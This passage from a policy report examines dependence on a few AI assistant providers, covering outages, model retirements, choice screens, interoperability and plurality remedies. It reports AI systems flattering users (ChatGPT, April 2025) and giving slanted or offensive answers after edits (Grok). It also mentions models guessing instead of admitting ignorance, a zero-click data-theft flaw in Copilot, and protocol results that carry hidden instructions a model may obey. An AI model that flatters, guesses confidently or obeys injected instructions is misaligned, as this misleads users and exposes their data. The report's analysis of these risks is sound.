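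The May edit was easy to spot because it affected answers about baseball. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, many readers might have taken the answers for Grok's normal view. Even those who suspected a slant might have kept using Grok, as people did in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

### Attacks on a connected assistant

An assistant that reads someone's mail, opens their files and uses their browser needs access to all three. An attacker who influences the assistant through one of them may be able to reach the others. With separate programs, breaking into one does not necessarily give access to the rest.

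In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw of this kind in the business version of Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security had found that an attacker could obtain information from the emails and files available to an employee's Copilot without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. Aim had reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May, so customers had nothing to install. Separate programs carry risks too, because each needs its own updates and many people reuse passwords. A well-defended assistant could have fewer break-ins than eight neglected programs, though each break-in might expose more.

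### What people do when an assistant disappears

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) points out that most research observes people while the assistant is working, which reveals little about how much they depend on it. Outages and bans create a natural experiment, because users lose the assistant for reasons unrelated to their own work that day.

Wu used outages to study developers of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records both the release of a new program and the trades it later makes, so Wu could measure the two separately. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by 33 percent, though the true drop could be anywhere from 8 to 51 percent. Releases were also 34 percent below their usual level two days later, and seemed to rebound on the third day. Over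 four days they were down by about 15 percent, so the developers had made up only part of the shortfall.

Programs already in use mostly kept running. The most common kind of trade, which profits from price differences between exchanges, ran at 99% of its usual rate during outages. Releases of contracts unrelated to trading didn't clearly fall either, which makes a general slowdown on those days a less likely explanation. These results fit how people use AI in such work, since they need it to write a program, but the finished program trades in milliseconds without consulting a model. Similarly, the bookkeeper's finished spreadsheet keeps working during an outage, while an agent that reads each invoice as it arrives would stop.

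Some of Wu's evidence is less clear. On a second network, Base, the number of new trading programs did not fall during outages, although two days after a long outage, 12 percent fewer operators released a new program. On Ethereum, trades that close out borrowers' bad loans were much rarer during outages, and Wu could not determine why. The blockchain also doesn't record which developers use AI, so Wu infers their dependence on it from the timing.

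The best-known national ban began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT. OpenAI then blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the daily work of more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. An earlier version, which this paper replaces, reported that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban.

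*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, and reached a different conclusion about beginners. It estimates that access to ChatGPT raised developers' productivity by 6.4 percent, with the gains mainly among novices. The two papers measured output differently and over different periods, which may explain the conflict. Together they suggest that losing ChatGPT in 2023 had modest effects on average, but it remains unclear who depended on it most.

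These estimates may not apply to 2026. *Beyond Code* argues that few Italian developers could have switched to another general assistant during the ban, because hardly any others existed. Today they could choose among several, so losing one would do less harm. But people now also hand over whole tasks they used to do themselves with some help, so losing every assistant at once could do more. Experience with an assistant may reduce the damage. Wu cites research in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it.

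### How quickly one provider can repair a fault

Central control also lets a provider repair a fault for everyone at once. On July 25, 2026, a faulty configuration update prevented some people from logging in to ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI reversed it within 51 minutes. An automatic system then reapplied the update, causing a second disruption of 34 minutes. In June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and up to 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI took about 15 hours to repair this fully, partly because it had no tool for quickly reconnecting the servers.

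| Fault | How it came to light | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's servers cut off, June 2025 | Immediate automatic alerts | About 15 hours |
| Cloudflare's oversized file, November 2025 | Automated test within minutes | About 3 hours for most traffic |
| Grok's offensive posts, July 2025 | Public posts on X | 16 hours |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Complaints from users | About 5 days |
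| Copilot's security flaw, 2025 | Report by outside researchers | About 4 months after the report |

Most of the repairs were fast once the company understood the problem, so the delay came from recognizing it. Machines can count failed requests, but a person has to judge whether an answer is too flattering, and a flaw that no attacker has used produces no symptoms.

Small independent tools can take much longer to repair. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes to open-source programs that replaced a model retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and analyzed the timing of 3,933 of them. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82 percent came after the shutdown date. Of these late changes, only 9 percent came within a week of the shutdown, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months.

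Some of the programs failed without anyone noticing. One that identified dog breeds from photographs had an error handler that returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Popular projects updated no more promptly than obscure ones, and developers who had been through an earlier model retirement did no better the next time. Only 8 percent switched to another company's model.

The figures partly overstate how many tools were broken. Among the confirmed late changes, 40 percent were repairs to a program in use, and 45 percent were planned changes that mentioned no failure. Some programs were probably idle. But Kim could find only programs that somebody eventually updated, so tools that stayed broken are missing from the data.

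Kim's evidence also counts against central control, because model makers caused these failures by retiring models on their own schedules. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before. Longer notice seems to help. For one OpenAI service with a year's notice, about 13 percent of changes came late, compared with 89 percent for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. The OpenAI service also required more rewriting, which may have encouraged developers to start early.

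### Failures that nobody reports

A case report can show that one edit reached millions of conversations, but not how often that happens. For outages, Wu's registry now gives a rough rate of 5,868 separate incidents in 22 months. Even this count depends on judgment, since Wu had to merge 35 reports that one Chinese company filed during a single outage. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) labels a short interruption an "AI incident" while stating that it caused no reported injury or other significant harm, so a rise in incidents need not mean a rise in harm.

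The causes are even less certain, because 95 percent of the companies' status reports give no cause. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a known cause, upstream cloud suppliers account for 27 percent and changes to software or settings for 20 percent. Companies may be more willing to explain an outage when a supplier is to blame, which would make the suppliers' share too high.

No comparable rate exists for changed instructions and retrained models, because providers don't publish a complete record of their edits. The ChatGPT and Grok cases could be rare mistakes or the most visible of many. They became public because the answers were embarrassing enough for users to share. Nobody would have filed an incident report about a slant as slight as the one in the history summaries that Shu and colleagues tested.

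## Interoperability and choice as a remedy

When ChatGPT began flattering people in April 2025, or when Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models in June 2026, users' quickest option was to open another assistant. *Interoperability*, the ability of rival products to connect to the same devices, services and user data on workable terms, would make that easier. If ChatGPT could answer spoken commands on a Google phone as Gemini does, operate the same apps and read the notes Gemini had saved, someone who distrusted Gemini would lose little by switching. Providers would have more reason to keep their answers good, and none would keep users merely because its assistant came with the phone.

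Whether choice works as a remedy depends on who sets the default assistant, what the phone's operating system lets rivals do, whether people can take their history with them when they switch, and whether every assistant can reach the same outside services. Regulators have acted mainly on defaults and operating system access.

### Choice screens

A choice screen lists several providers and makes the user pick one before continuing. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, few Google users switched to Bing when they were made to choose, and Europe's experience is similar. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google’s General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) cites research showing that the market shares of Google Search and Chrome fell by less than 2 percent after the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest platforms, required choice screens for them. The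 International Center for Law & Economics, which criticizes a British plan for more such screens, calls the effects of earlier ones "modest and short-lived".

Some of those screens were a weak test. In Britain, Google shows its Android choice screen only when someone sets up a device. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, calculates that about 20 percent of the Android devices in use display it each year. More than a quarter of users have had their phone for at least three years. A browser choice screen that Microsoft had to display in Europe malfunctioned for 14 months because of a software bug. In Russia, by contrast, the local search engine Yandex, which was already well known there, gained share after a choice screen reached Android phones in 2017. ChatGPT is well known almost everywhere, so a screen that included it might lead more people to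 switch than one offering Bing.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google show about 12 services on Android phones and in Chrome, partly chosen and ordered at random. Users could also try a service for a limited period and then choose again. On September 23 the CMA (2026) published a revised version that would admit AI assistants if they meet technical and security criteria, and would prompt people about their choice every year. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that the trial would last at least a week. Google objected that repeated screens tire people, and the CMA replied that one short prompt a year is a small burden.

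The test-drive has the best experimental support. A third of the people who switched to Bing for $10 in the Allcott experiment kept it after the payments ended. But nobody will pay British users to try a rival, and those who volunteer may already have been curious.

The CMA plans to look at awareness and engagement when judging success, because a person can consider every option and sensibly stay with Google. Cooper and Arnao answer that awareness without switching gives Google no stronger incentive to improve. Switching is the better measure for the problem of framing, because a bookkeeper who can name twelve assistants but asks one of them everything still gets one company's account of the pension reform.

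EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that Google contests the plan to include assistants, OpenAI wants wider eligibility, and the search company DuckDuckGo fears that the method of allocating places favors large AI apps. The News Media Association, which represents publishers, argues that assistants send so few readers to original sites that shifting searches to them would cut publishers' revenue. The browsing records of Shi and colleagues support the point about readers. The CMA would require listed services to attribute publishers' content clearly, but attribution doesn't earn publishers money unless readers click through to their sites.

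The CMA expected to decide on a user choice rule for Google search by the end of 2026 and was still weighing responses on November 5 (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*). It had imposed three other requirements on Google search in June. One gives publishers control over the use of their search content in generative AI (CMA, 2026, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*), and the others cover fair ranking and data portability.

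### Limits on paying for the default

Cooper and Arnao mainly object that the British measures do not address Google's payments to other companies. More than 2 billion British searches a month go through Apple's Safari browser, where Google is the default, and a choice screen in Google's own products will not affect them.

The American court that found Google liable in 2024 addressed such contracts in September 2025, when it barred exclusive deals for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. The order covers Google's general assistant as well as its search engine. The court did not ban payments, partly because it feared harming companies that rely on them, such as the browser maker Mozilla. Kandula, Cohney and Mayer note in *Competition by Design* that the court also limited default agreements to one year and told Google to share certain search data with "qualified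 competitors".

A one-year limit gives rivals a chance to bid each year, but Google can still outbid a company that earns less from each search. State enforcers have asked the appeals court to ban the payments altogether, warning that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, also considers the remedies far too mild for the offense. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

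The order could still change a great deal. The enforcers want to reverse the part that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google asked the court in October to throw out the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides requested oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026. The two sides were still arguing in the trial court in October about how far the existing order reaches.

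Cooper and Arnao see Google's hold on distribution spreading to assistants, and point to Apple's agreement to use Gemini for the iPhone's AI features. The agreement differs from a default deal because Apple's name stays on the assistant while Google supplies the underlying model. Someone who switched from Gemini to Siri might therefore still be using a related model under a different brand.

### An experiment with defaults on phones

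Allcott and colleagues could not test phones, where most searches take place. In a paper on the Knight-Georgetown Institute's site, Kandula and colleagues describe their design for a larger experiment that includes phones. It has 15 groups, six on desktop computers and nine on iPhones.

| What participants do | Desktop | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | Yes | Yes |
| Change their default search engine and keep the change for at least seven days | Yes | Yes |
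| Change it, with no minimum period | Yes | Yes |
| Select a default, which may be the current one | Yes | Yes |
| Read about DuckDuckGo, with encouragement to switch | Yes | Yes |
| Install an extension that makes DuckDuckGo the default | Yes | No |
| Choose from a list of five search engines | No | Yes |
| Choose from the same list with Google last | No | Yes |
| Choose from the same list without Google | No | Yes |
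| Run a script that makes DuckDuckGo the default | No | Yes |

On iPhones, the researchers use Apple's Shortcuts feature to change the setting automatically and collect browsing histories that participants export from Safari. They measure participants' behavior and opinions of search engines, then measure again later to see whether any change lasted. Comparing the two lists that include Google will show how much its position matters. The researchers will also compare people who must switch search engines with people who only have to select one, which will show what a forced trial adds.

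The paper gives no sample size or results, because the researchers were still collecting data when they wrote it in September 2025. If people think better of rivals after using them, the researchers would conclude that Google's reputation rests partly on lack of exposure to rivals, and that sharing Google's data with them is unlikely to change the market much. The conclusion about data sharing doesn't necessarily follow, because a rival could suffer from both unfamiliarity and poorer results. In the Allcott experiment, using Bing for two weeks closed only about a third of the gap in ratings. No group in the paper's experiment tests an AI assistant, so the experiment can't establish how people would choose one.

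### Access to the phone's own functions

An assistant that people must find and open is at a disadvantage against one they can start with a spoken phrase. Phones usually listen for that phrase with a small detector on low-power hardware and start the full assistant only when they hear it. A rival without access to that hardware must either keep its own app running, which drains the battery, or rely on the user to tap its icon. It may also be unable to read the screen or press buttons in other apps.

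Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must give developers free and effective access to features that Android controls. In January 2026, the Commission opened a procedure to specify how Google must do this for 11 features relevant to AI, and it adopted its decision on July 16, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). The features include wake-word detection, sensor access and screen automation, according to Home Assistant's *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026), which was written by a developer whom the Commission consulted and whose product stands to gain. The April draft from the European Commission (2026) also covered the long press on the home button and the contextual data that an assistant receives when a user opens it. Users could then have a rival assistant act inside their apps, as Gemini does when it turns a grocery list into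 an order.

Two European Commission decisions give Google until July 2027 to open Android to other AI assistants and until January 2027 to share search data, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. The decisions carry no fine, and PPC Land (2026) notes that they do not assess whether Google broke the law. Google confirmed in late September that it had challenged both at the EU's General Court, but they remain in force unless the court suspends them. The Android deadline is still seven months away, so nobody can yet measure whether equal access changes which assistant people use.

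### Moving an assistant's memory

A user's history with an assistant may do more than any default to keep her from switching. The bookkeeper in the earlier example would gain $52 a year from a better assistant, but she would first have to spend four hours, worth $100, explaining her work to it. If she could import her old assistant's notes and spend only half an hour correcting them, the cost would fall to $12.50, and she would recover it in about three months.

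Some parts of that history are easier to move than others. ChatGPT has let people download their past chats since 2023. EU data-protection law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided to a company, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company draws from that data. The bookkeeper's chats would qualify, but her assistant's notes on how she likes to work might not. The permissions she gave the assistant to read her mailbox or calendar do not transfer at all.

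In June, the CMA imposed a data-portability requirement that obliges Google to share data with third-party services, according to *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026). The requirement applies to search, and the CMA left the Gemini assistant out of the designation that its search rules are based on.

Cooper and Arnao note that evidence on portability rules is sparse, and cite research in which businesses struggled to process the unstructured data that customers brought them. That difficulty matters less for assistants, because language models are good at reading old messages. The greater problem is that the imported history may contain errors. If a user's first assistant wrongly recorded that a client is exempt from a tax, the import gives the second assistant the same false note, and the two will agree about it. A portable history therefore makes it easier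 to switch assistants, but it also makes the second assistant's opinion less independent of the first's.

### One protocol for every service

An assistant is of little use for bookings or invoices if it can't reach the companies that handle them. Without a common protocol, five assistants and 200 services need up to 1,000 separate connections, which favors the provider with the most staff and customers. A common protocol reduces the total to 205, because each assistant and each service builds only one connection.

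Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a body under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software. A service that uses the protocol publishes a list of functions, such as "find a table" or "cancel an order", with a short description of each. The assistant's model reads the list, picks a function and sends the details the function needs. The service returns a result, which the model puts into words for the user.

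This helps a new assistant compete with ChatGPT, but it weakens the services that assistants use. A restaurant app shows people its brand, ranking and reviews, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a table may see one suggestion and never learn which of three booking services supplied it. If all three offer the same functions, the assistant's provider can switch between them unnoticed, favor its own service, or charge them for being picked.

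An open protocol can increase competition among assistants while making the assistant the only product people look at. Services can refuse to connect, since the protocol doesn't require them to accept any assistant. Screen automation makes it harder for them to refuse, because the assistant uses the ordinary app as its user would.

### Security and privacy objections

Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions bypasses safety guardrails in the hardware. The danger is real, though Google has an obvious interest in warning of it. An assistant that can also press buttons could do more than leak files if it had a flaw like Copilot's in 2025.

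Gemini has the same powers, so some of the risk comes with the permissions, whoever holds them. A rival's assistant may add more, because Google can't inspect its code or control its updates as it can with Gemini. The law allows for this by letting Google take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect Android's integrity. An analysis on a Wolters Kluwer blog argues that the July decision's treatment of integrity returns some control to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and lets it keep control of one point of access for longer. Google's security checks could stop a dangerous app or delay a good competitor, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which.

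The search-data order raises a separate privacy problem. In *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, Sood (2026) reports Google's argument that personal queries could reach rivals without sufficient anonymization. Removing names is not enough to make search records anonymous. In 2006 AOL published search records under numbers instead of names, and reporters identified a woman from her searches. The Commission's order covers anonymized data, and withholding rare queries would protect people further. But small search engines have the least data of their own on rare queries, so withholding them also reduces what rivals gain. Allcott and colleagues estimate that even full access to Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly.

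Portable memory and open protocols carry risks that a gatekeeper's refusal would not prevent. The bookkeeper's exported history includes information about her clients, who have not agreed to the move. A service connected through a protocol can return text with hidden instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from the user. If many assistants rely on the same connecting software, a flaw in it can expose them all. Asking the user to approve each payment or message limits the damage but makes the assistant slower to use.

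### Influence and shared error

How much choice reduces a provider's influence depends on how many people switch. Suppose 60 percent of a country gets all its information from assistant A, and nobody else uses it. Under Prat's formula, the upper bound on A's power is 1, the maximum, which in the worst case is enough to elect anyone. If one in fifty of its users leaves, roughly what Europe's choice screens achieved for search, A still has 58.8 percent of attention and the bound stays at 1. If a third of its users move to assistant B, A's share falls to 40 percent and its bound to 0.67. This reduces influence only if B does not slant the same way. If both assistants run on one model with one slant, that model still has 60 percent of attention.

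The gain is smaller for shared error. Suppose A and B each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to the figures that Kohli and Begin and colleagues found for models from different families. Both are then wrong on 4.6 percent of questions, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. Before anyone switched to B, a wrong answer from A misled all its users. After some people switch, fewer mistakes reach everyone, because B correctly answers more than half of the questions A gets wrong. But the people who switched are still misled as often as before, since B has the same error rate as A.

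She would do better to ask both assistants. They would disagree on 10.8 percent of questions, which would alert her to a mistake, and agree on a wrong answer to 4.6 percent. But on a choice screen she picks only one default, and a single device-wide setting then sends more of her requests to it. With full access to her phone, the new assistant can take over as many of her tasks as the old one did. These measures mainly reduce the share of people who rely on the same assistant, and do little to reduce one person's dependence on a single system.

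Interoperability helps more with outages. If a second assistant already has the bookkeeper's notes and permissions, she can keep working when the first one fails, even if both models make the same mistakes about tax. The second assistant doesn't help if both depend on the supplier that has failed, as ChatGPT and Claude reportedly did on the day of the Cloudflare fault.

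## Plurality as a remedy

Even if switching assistants were free and effortless, a bookkeeper might ask only one about any given subject. Supporters of plurality want her information to come from several sources or systems that are independent enough to make different errors and frame things differently. They use "plurality" for four different arrangements. Suppose she asks whether the US government should provide universal health care, a question that depends on both evidence and values.

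| Kind of plurality | What she sees | What one company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies offer assistants | One answer, though her neighbor may see another company's | Everything in her answer |
| Several models behind one interface | Two answers side by side, perhaps one stressing patients' bills and the other taxes | Which models to run and how to summarize their differences |
| Several viewpoints in one answer | A paragraph for and a paragraph against | Which views to include and how to word them |
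| Several original sources she can open | An answer next to a government cost estimate, a doctors' survey and a think tank's critique | Which sources to list and how to word the answer |

### Several companies

Rival assistants offset each other's slants only if they lean in different directions, and most of the leading ones seem to lean the same way. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers to questions about 20 contested issues, such as abortion and school vouchers. The researchers adapted most of the questions from Reddit posts and did not tell participants which model had written an answer.

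People on the more liberal side of an issue gave GPT 5.4's ordinary answers an average approval of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people on the more conservative side gave them 0.60. Answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama had smaller gaps in the same direction. Grok's approval was almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but it leaned left on some issues and right on others. A gap in approval doesn't prove that an answer is slanted, because an accurate statement can annoy one side more than the other.

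*POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025), an earlier test of 27 models, also found that most lean left by default. But the models differed in how much of the possible range of political positions they would express, from 1 percent to 67 percent. Someone who switches assistants may therefore get a similar slant on a neutral question, but may also find that one assistant will give the case against universal health care and another won't.

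Competition law protects this kind of plurality only incidentally. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on media plurality explains that regulators reviewing a merger usually ask whether prices will rise. Its example is 21st Century Fox's 2017 bid for the broadcaster Sky, which posed no such risk but drew objections over news plurality. A merger of two free assistants could likewise reduce plurality without any user paying more.

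Having more companies could also divide people into camps, if conservatives chose one assistant and liberals another. Stray and colleagues would rather have an information source that everyone trusts than several that are each trusted by only one of the hostile groups. They still want more than one such assistant, which would limit the damage if one became slanted.

A publicly funded assistant would add a provider that doesn't depend on advertising or subscriptions. Switzerland took a step toward one in September 2025, when ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with openly documented training data and methods. Outsiders can examine its training data, which they can't do with GPT or Gemini. But someone still has to pay for the app, search index and computers needed to turn the model into an assistant. A public model trained on much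 the same web text as commercial ones may also share their errors.

Public money also brings a risk of political control. The Knight essay describes records from Peru that link payments by President Alberto Fujimori's security chief to neutral or favorable coverage in most of the country's television networks and newspapers. A government that funded an assistant could apply pressure more cheaply, by threatening to cut its budget. Long-term funding and a board that ministers can't dismiss would help, as they do for some public broadcasters. A nonprofit could avoid depending on public money by running an open-weight model, but its assistant would inherit any slant the developer had trained into the model. It is unclear whether many people would use either kind of assistant.

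### Several models behind one interface

Microsoft sells two versions of this idea in Researcher, the part of Copilot that writes long reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post from March, describes a mode called Council that gives the same question to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. Each writes a complete report, and a third model, the judge, writes a cover letter explaining where the two reports agree, where they differ and what each adds. In the health care example, the judge might write that one report predicts a much larger tax increase than the other.

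Users have to select Council from a menu, and Microsoft's support page describes it as an early-access feature. The default is Critique, in which one model drafts a report and another checks and improves it. Users get only the final version, so they may never learn where the two models differed.

In Microsoft's tests on 100 research tasks, Critique scored about 14 percent higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper and was more accurate than Researcher with a single model. An OpenAI model graded the reports and may have favored those that an OpenAI model helped to write. The blog post gives no results for Council, so it offers no evidence that showing people disagreement helps them reach better conclusions. Council also depends on the judge, because users who read only the cover letter will miss any disagreement it leaves out.

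Extra models cost money. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the average cost per task in its main set of tests at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $1.99 for Gemini 4 Argon at a temporary discount. Running both would cost 61 percent more than running GPT-6 Astra alone. But a second model can be much cheaper than the first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 percent of the cost.

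The models can run at the same time, so the user waits for the slower one and then for the summary. Reading two reports takes longer, and few people would do it to choose a restaurant. It makes more sense for a tax return or a medical decision, where one mistake can be worse than spending an extra hour.

### Guessing when a model doesn't know

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests their recall of facts in fields such as law, health and business. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and admissions of not knowing. The questions have answers, so a high rate means that a model often guesses when it should admit ignorance.

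| Model, fall 2026 | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A model that guesses often can still answer many questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68 percent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 70 percent of the questions it didn't get right, an even higher rate than GPT-6.2 Astra's. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 percent of the questions right and only 5 percent wrong.

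These differences are compatible with the finding that models often make the same mistakes. Most studies behind that finding compared the answers models gave when both were wrong, often on multiple-choice tests, while the guessing rate measures whether a model gives an answer at all. Two models can lack the same information but differ in how often they guess.

Suppose two models lack the same 100 facts. If one guesses as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon and the other as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, the first gives 4 wrong answers and the second gives 59, so at most 4 can match. In at least 55 cases, the user sees an answer from only one model, which gives her a reason to check. If both models guess on the same 59 questions and choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as pairs of models did on one leaderboard, she sees about 35 matching wrong answers that appear to confirm each other.

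A cautious second model can therefore be useful even if it has no information that the first one lacks. But an interface that counts votes and ignores models that decline to answer would hide the warning those models give by declining. Caution also doesn't help when both models confidently make the same mistake, such as misreading a tax rule. And people can't always choose the cautious models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google was offering Carbon only to selected users.

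### Several viewpoints in one answer

*Pluralistic alignment* means training or prompting a model to serve people with different values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three forms.

*Overton pluralism* presents all the reasonable views on a subject. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream opinion accepts. *Steerable pluralism* lets a user or developer ask for a particular perspective, such as that of a small employer on health care. *Distributional pluralism* makes a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If 60 percent of people favored universal health care, about six in ten answers would favor it. Each reader could still see only one side, so this form does little for the bookkeeper.

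Developers can produce an Overton answer in several ways. One earlier system consulted models trained to represent different communities and used another model to combine their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several views itself, so the other models don't have to be run. Stray and colleagues told GPT 5.4 to write a short paragraph for each side, then a sentence acknowledging the tradeoffs.

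Their participants liked the balanced answers, which had an average approval of 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side. One-sided answers got about 0.75 from people who agreed with them and less than 0.5 from people who didn't. Compared with answers people agreed with, balance lowered approval only slightly on average, but the drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent among conservatives on abortion. The study didn't measure whether the answers were accurate or changed anyone's opinion. Approval can be a poor guide to quality, since OpenAI found that training on users' ratings had probably contributed to ChatGPT flattering people.

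Giving both sides equal space can mislead when the evidence clearly favors one. Some participants complained that the balanced answers invented a second side. One said there was no legitimate case for school vouchers. That is a partisan opinion about a policy, but the same complaint would be justified if an assistant gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism. Stray and colleagues avoided most such cases by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. The health care question involves both values and facts. An assistant can present two views on whether people should pay for each other's care without treating a discredited cost estimate as equal to a sound one.

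*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction measurable by separating *coverage* from *validity*. Coverage is the share of the views people hold or consider defensible that an answer includes. Validity is the share of the answer's views that people hold or consider defensible. Suppose there are four such views on health care, and an assistant presents three of them along with two that it made up. The answer's coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Adding invented views can't raise the coverage, but it lowers the validity. Someone still has to decide which views belong on the list, and that gives them some power over the framing.

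Covering many views is also different from sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. A provider that trains its assistant to sound moderate might therefore cause it to leave out legitimate positions.

One provider still chooses the viewpoints and their wording. If its assistant gives one paragraph for universal health care and one against, the bookkeeper may not learn that a government could offer a public plan alongside private insurance. But even an imperfect account of the opposing case gives her something to look up. One of the search experiments by Epstein and colleagues removed the effect of biased rankings by alternating pages from opposing sides, so opposing material can counteract a slant even when one company controls the results.

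Personalization could undo this by giving each user a different single view. Marchal and colleagues expect future assistants to remember users' preferences for long periods and anticipate what they want. An assistant might notice that the bookkeeper skips arguments for universal health care and stop showing them. A provider could instead personalize the length and examples of its answers but give everyone the same set of views. The small average loss of approval suggests that most people would accept this. But a provider might not do this if it feared losing customers to a more agreeable rival, so competition could reduce the range of views in each answer.

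### Original sources the reader can open

Readers who open an assistant's original sources can see what it left out and how they worded what it reported. Most people don't open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested whether displaying the sources differently would change this. In the study, 394 Americans used a chatbot to research one of three contested questions, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay about it. The chatbot always searched the web, but each participant saw its sources in one of five ways.

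| Interface | Where the sources appeared | Average times a participant moved the pointer over one |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | Nowhere | None to measure |
| Collapsible list | Behind a button | 3.8 |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over each citation | 5.2 |
| Footer | In full below each answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar | Beside the matching text | 24.0 |

Participants seemed to pay more attention to sources that were always visible, although a pointer can cross a large card by accident. Few clicked through to a source. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with the hover card to 0.85 with the collapsible list. A preview may have satisfied people who would otherwise have opened the page. The display had little effect on how credible or satisfying participants found the chatbot.

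Displaying sources also didn't reliably help people feel better informed. When the chatbot gave few citations, people who saw them in a footer or sidebar reported learning less than people who saw no sources. The gap shrank as citations increased and, based on He and Liu's estimates, would close at roughly 25. Interest in the topic followed a similar pattern for the sidebar and hover card. But participants rated their own knowledge and weren't tested on what they had learned.

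The sidebar was the only display that increased people's agreement with the claim they were researching. A constant display of sources may make an answer more persuasive even when nobody reads them. This evidence is weak, though, because only the sidebar's effect was statistically significant by the usual test among the eight estimates for agreement, and He and Liu also examined several other outcomes, which raises the risk of a chance result.

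### Which kind addresses which problem

Original sources are the strongest remedy for framing power because they let the reader see the information without the assistant's wording. They can also expose a shared error, if the reader opens them and they don't all repeat it. A list of sources that nobody opens addresses neither problem and may make a slanted answer more convincing.

Including several viewpoints in one answer weakens the effect of framing without giving the reader extra work. The viewpoints don't protect against shared failure, because the same false figure can appear in all of them.

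Using several models behind one interface is the most practical check on errors, provided that the models lack different facts or differ in how readily they decline to answer when they lack one. It does less to counter slanted framing if the models share the same slant, and all of them become unavailable if the interface fails.

Having several companies offer assistants has the same strengths and limits as making it easier to switch between them. It helps during outages and reduces any one company's reach, but it does little for a person who asks only one assistant.

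## Auditing as a remedy

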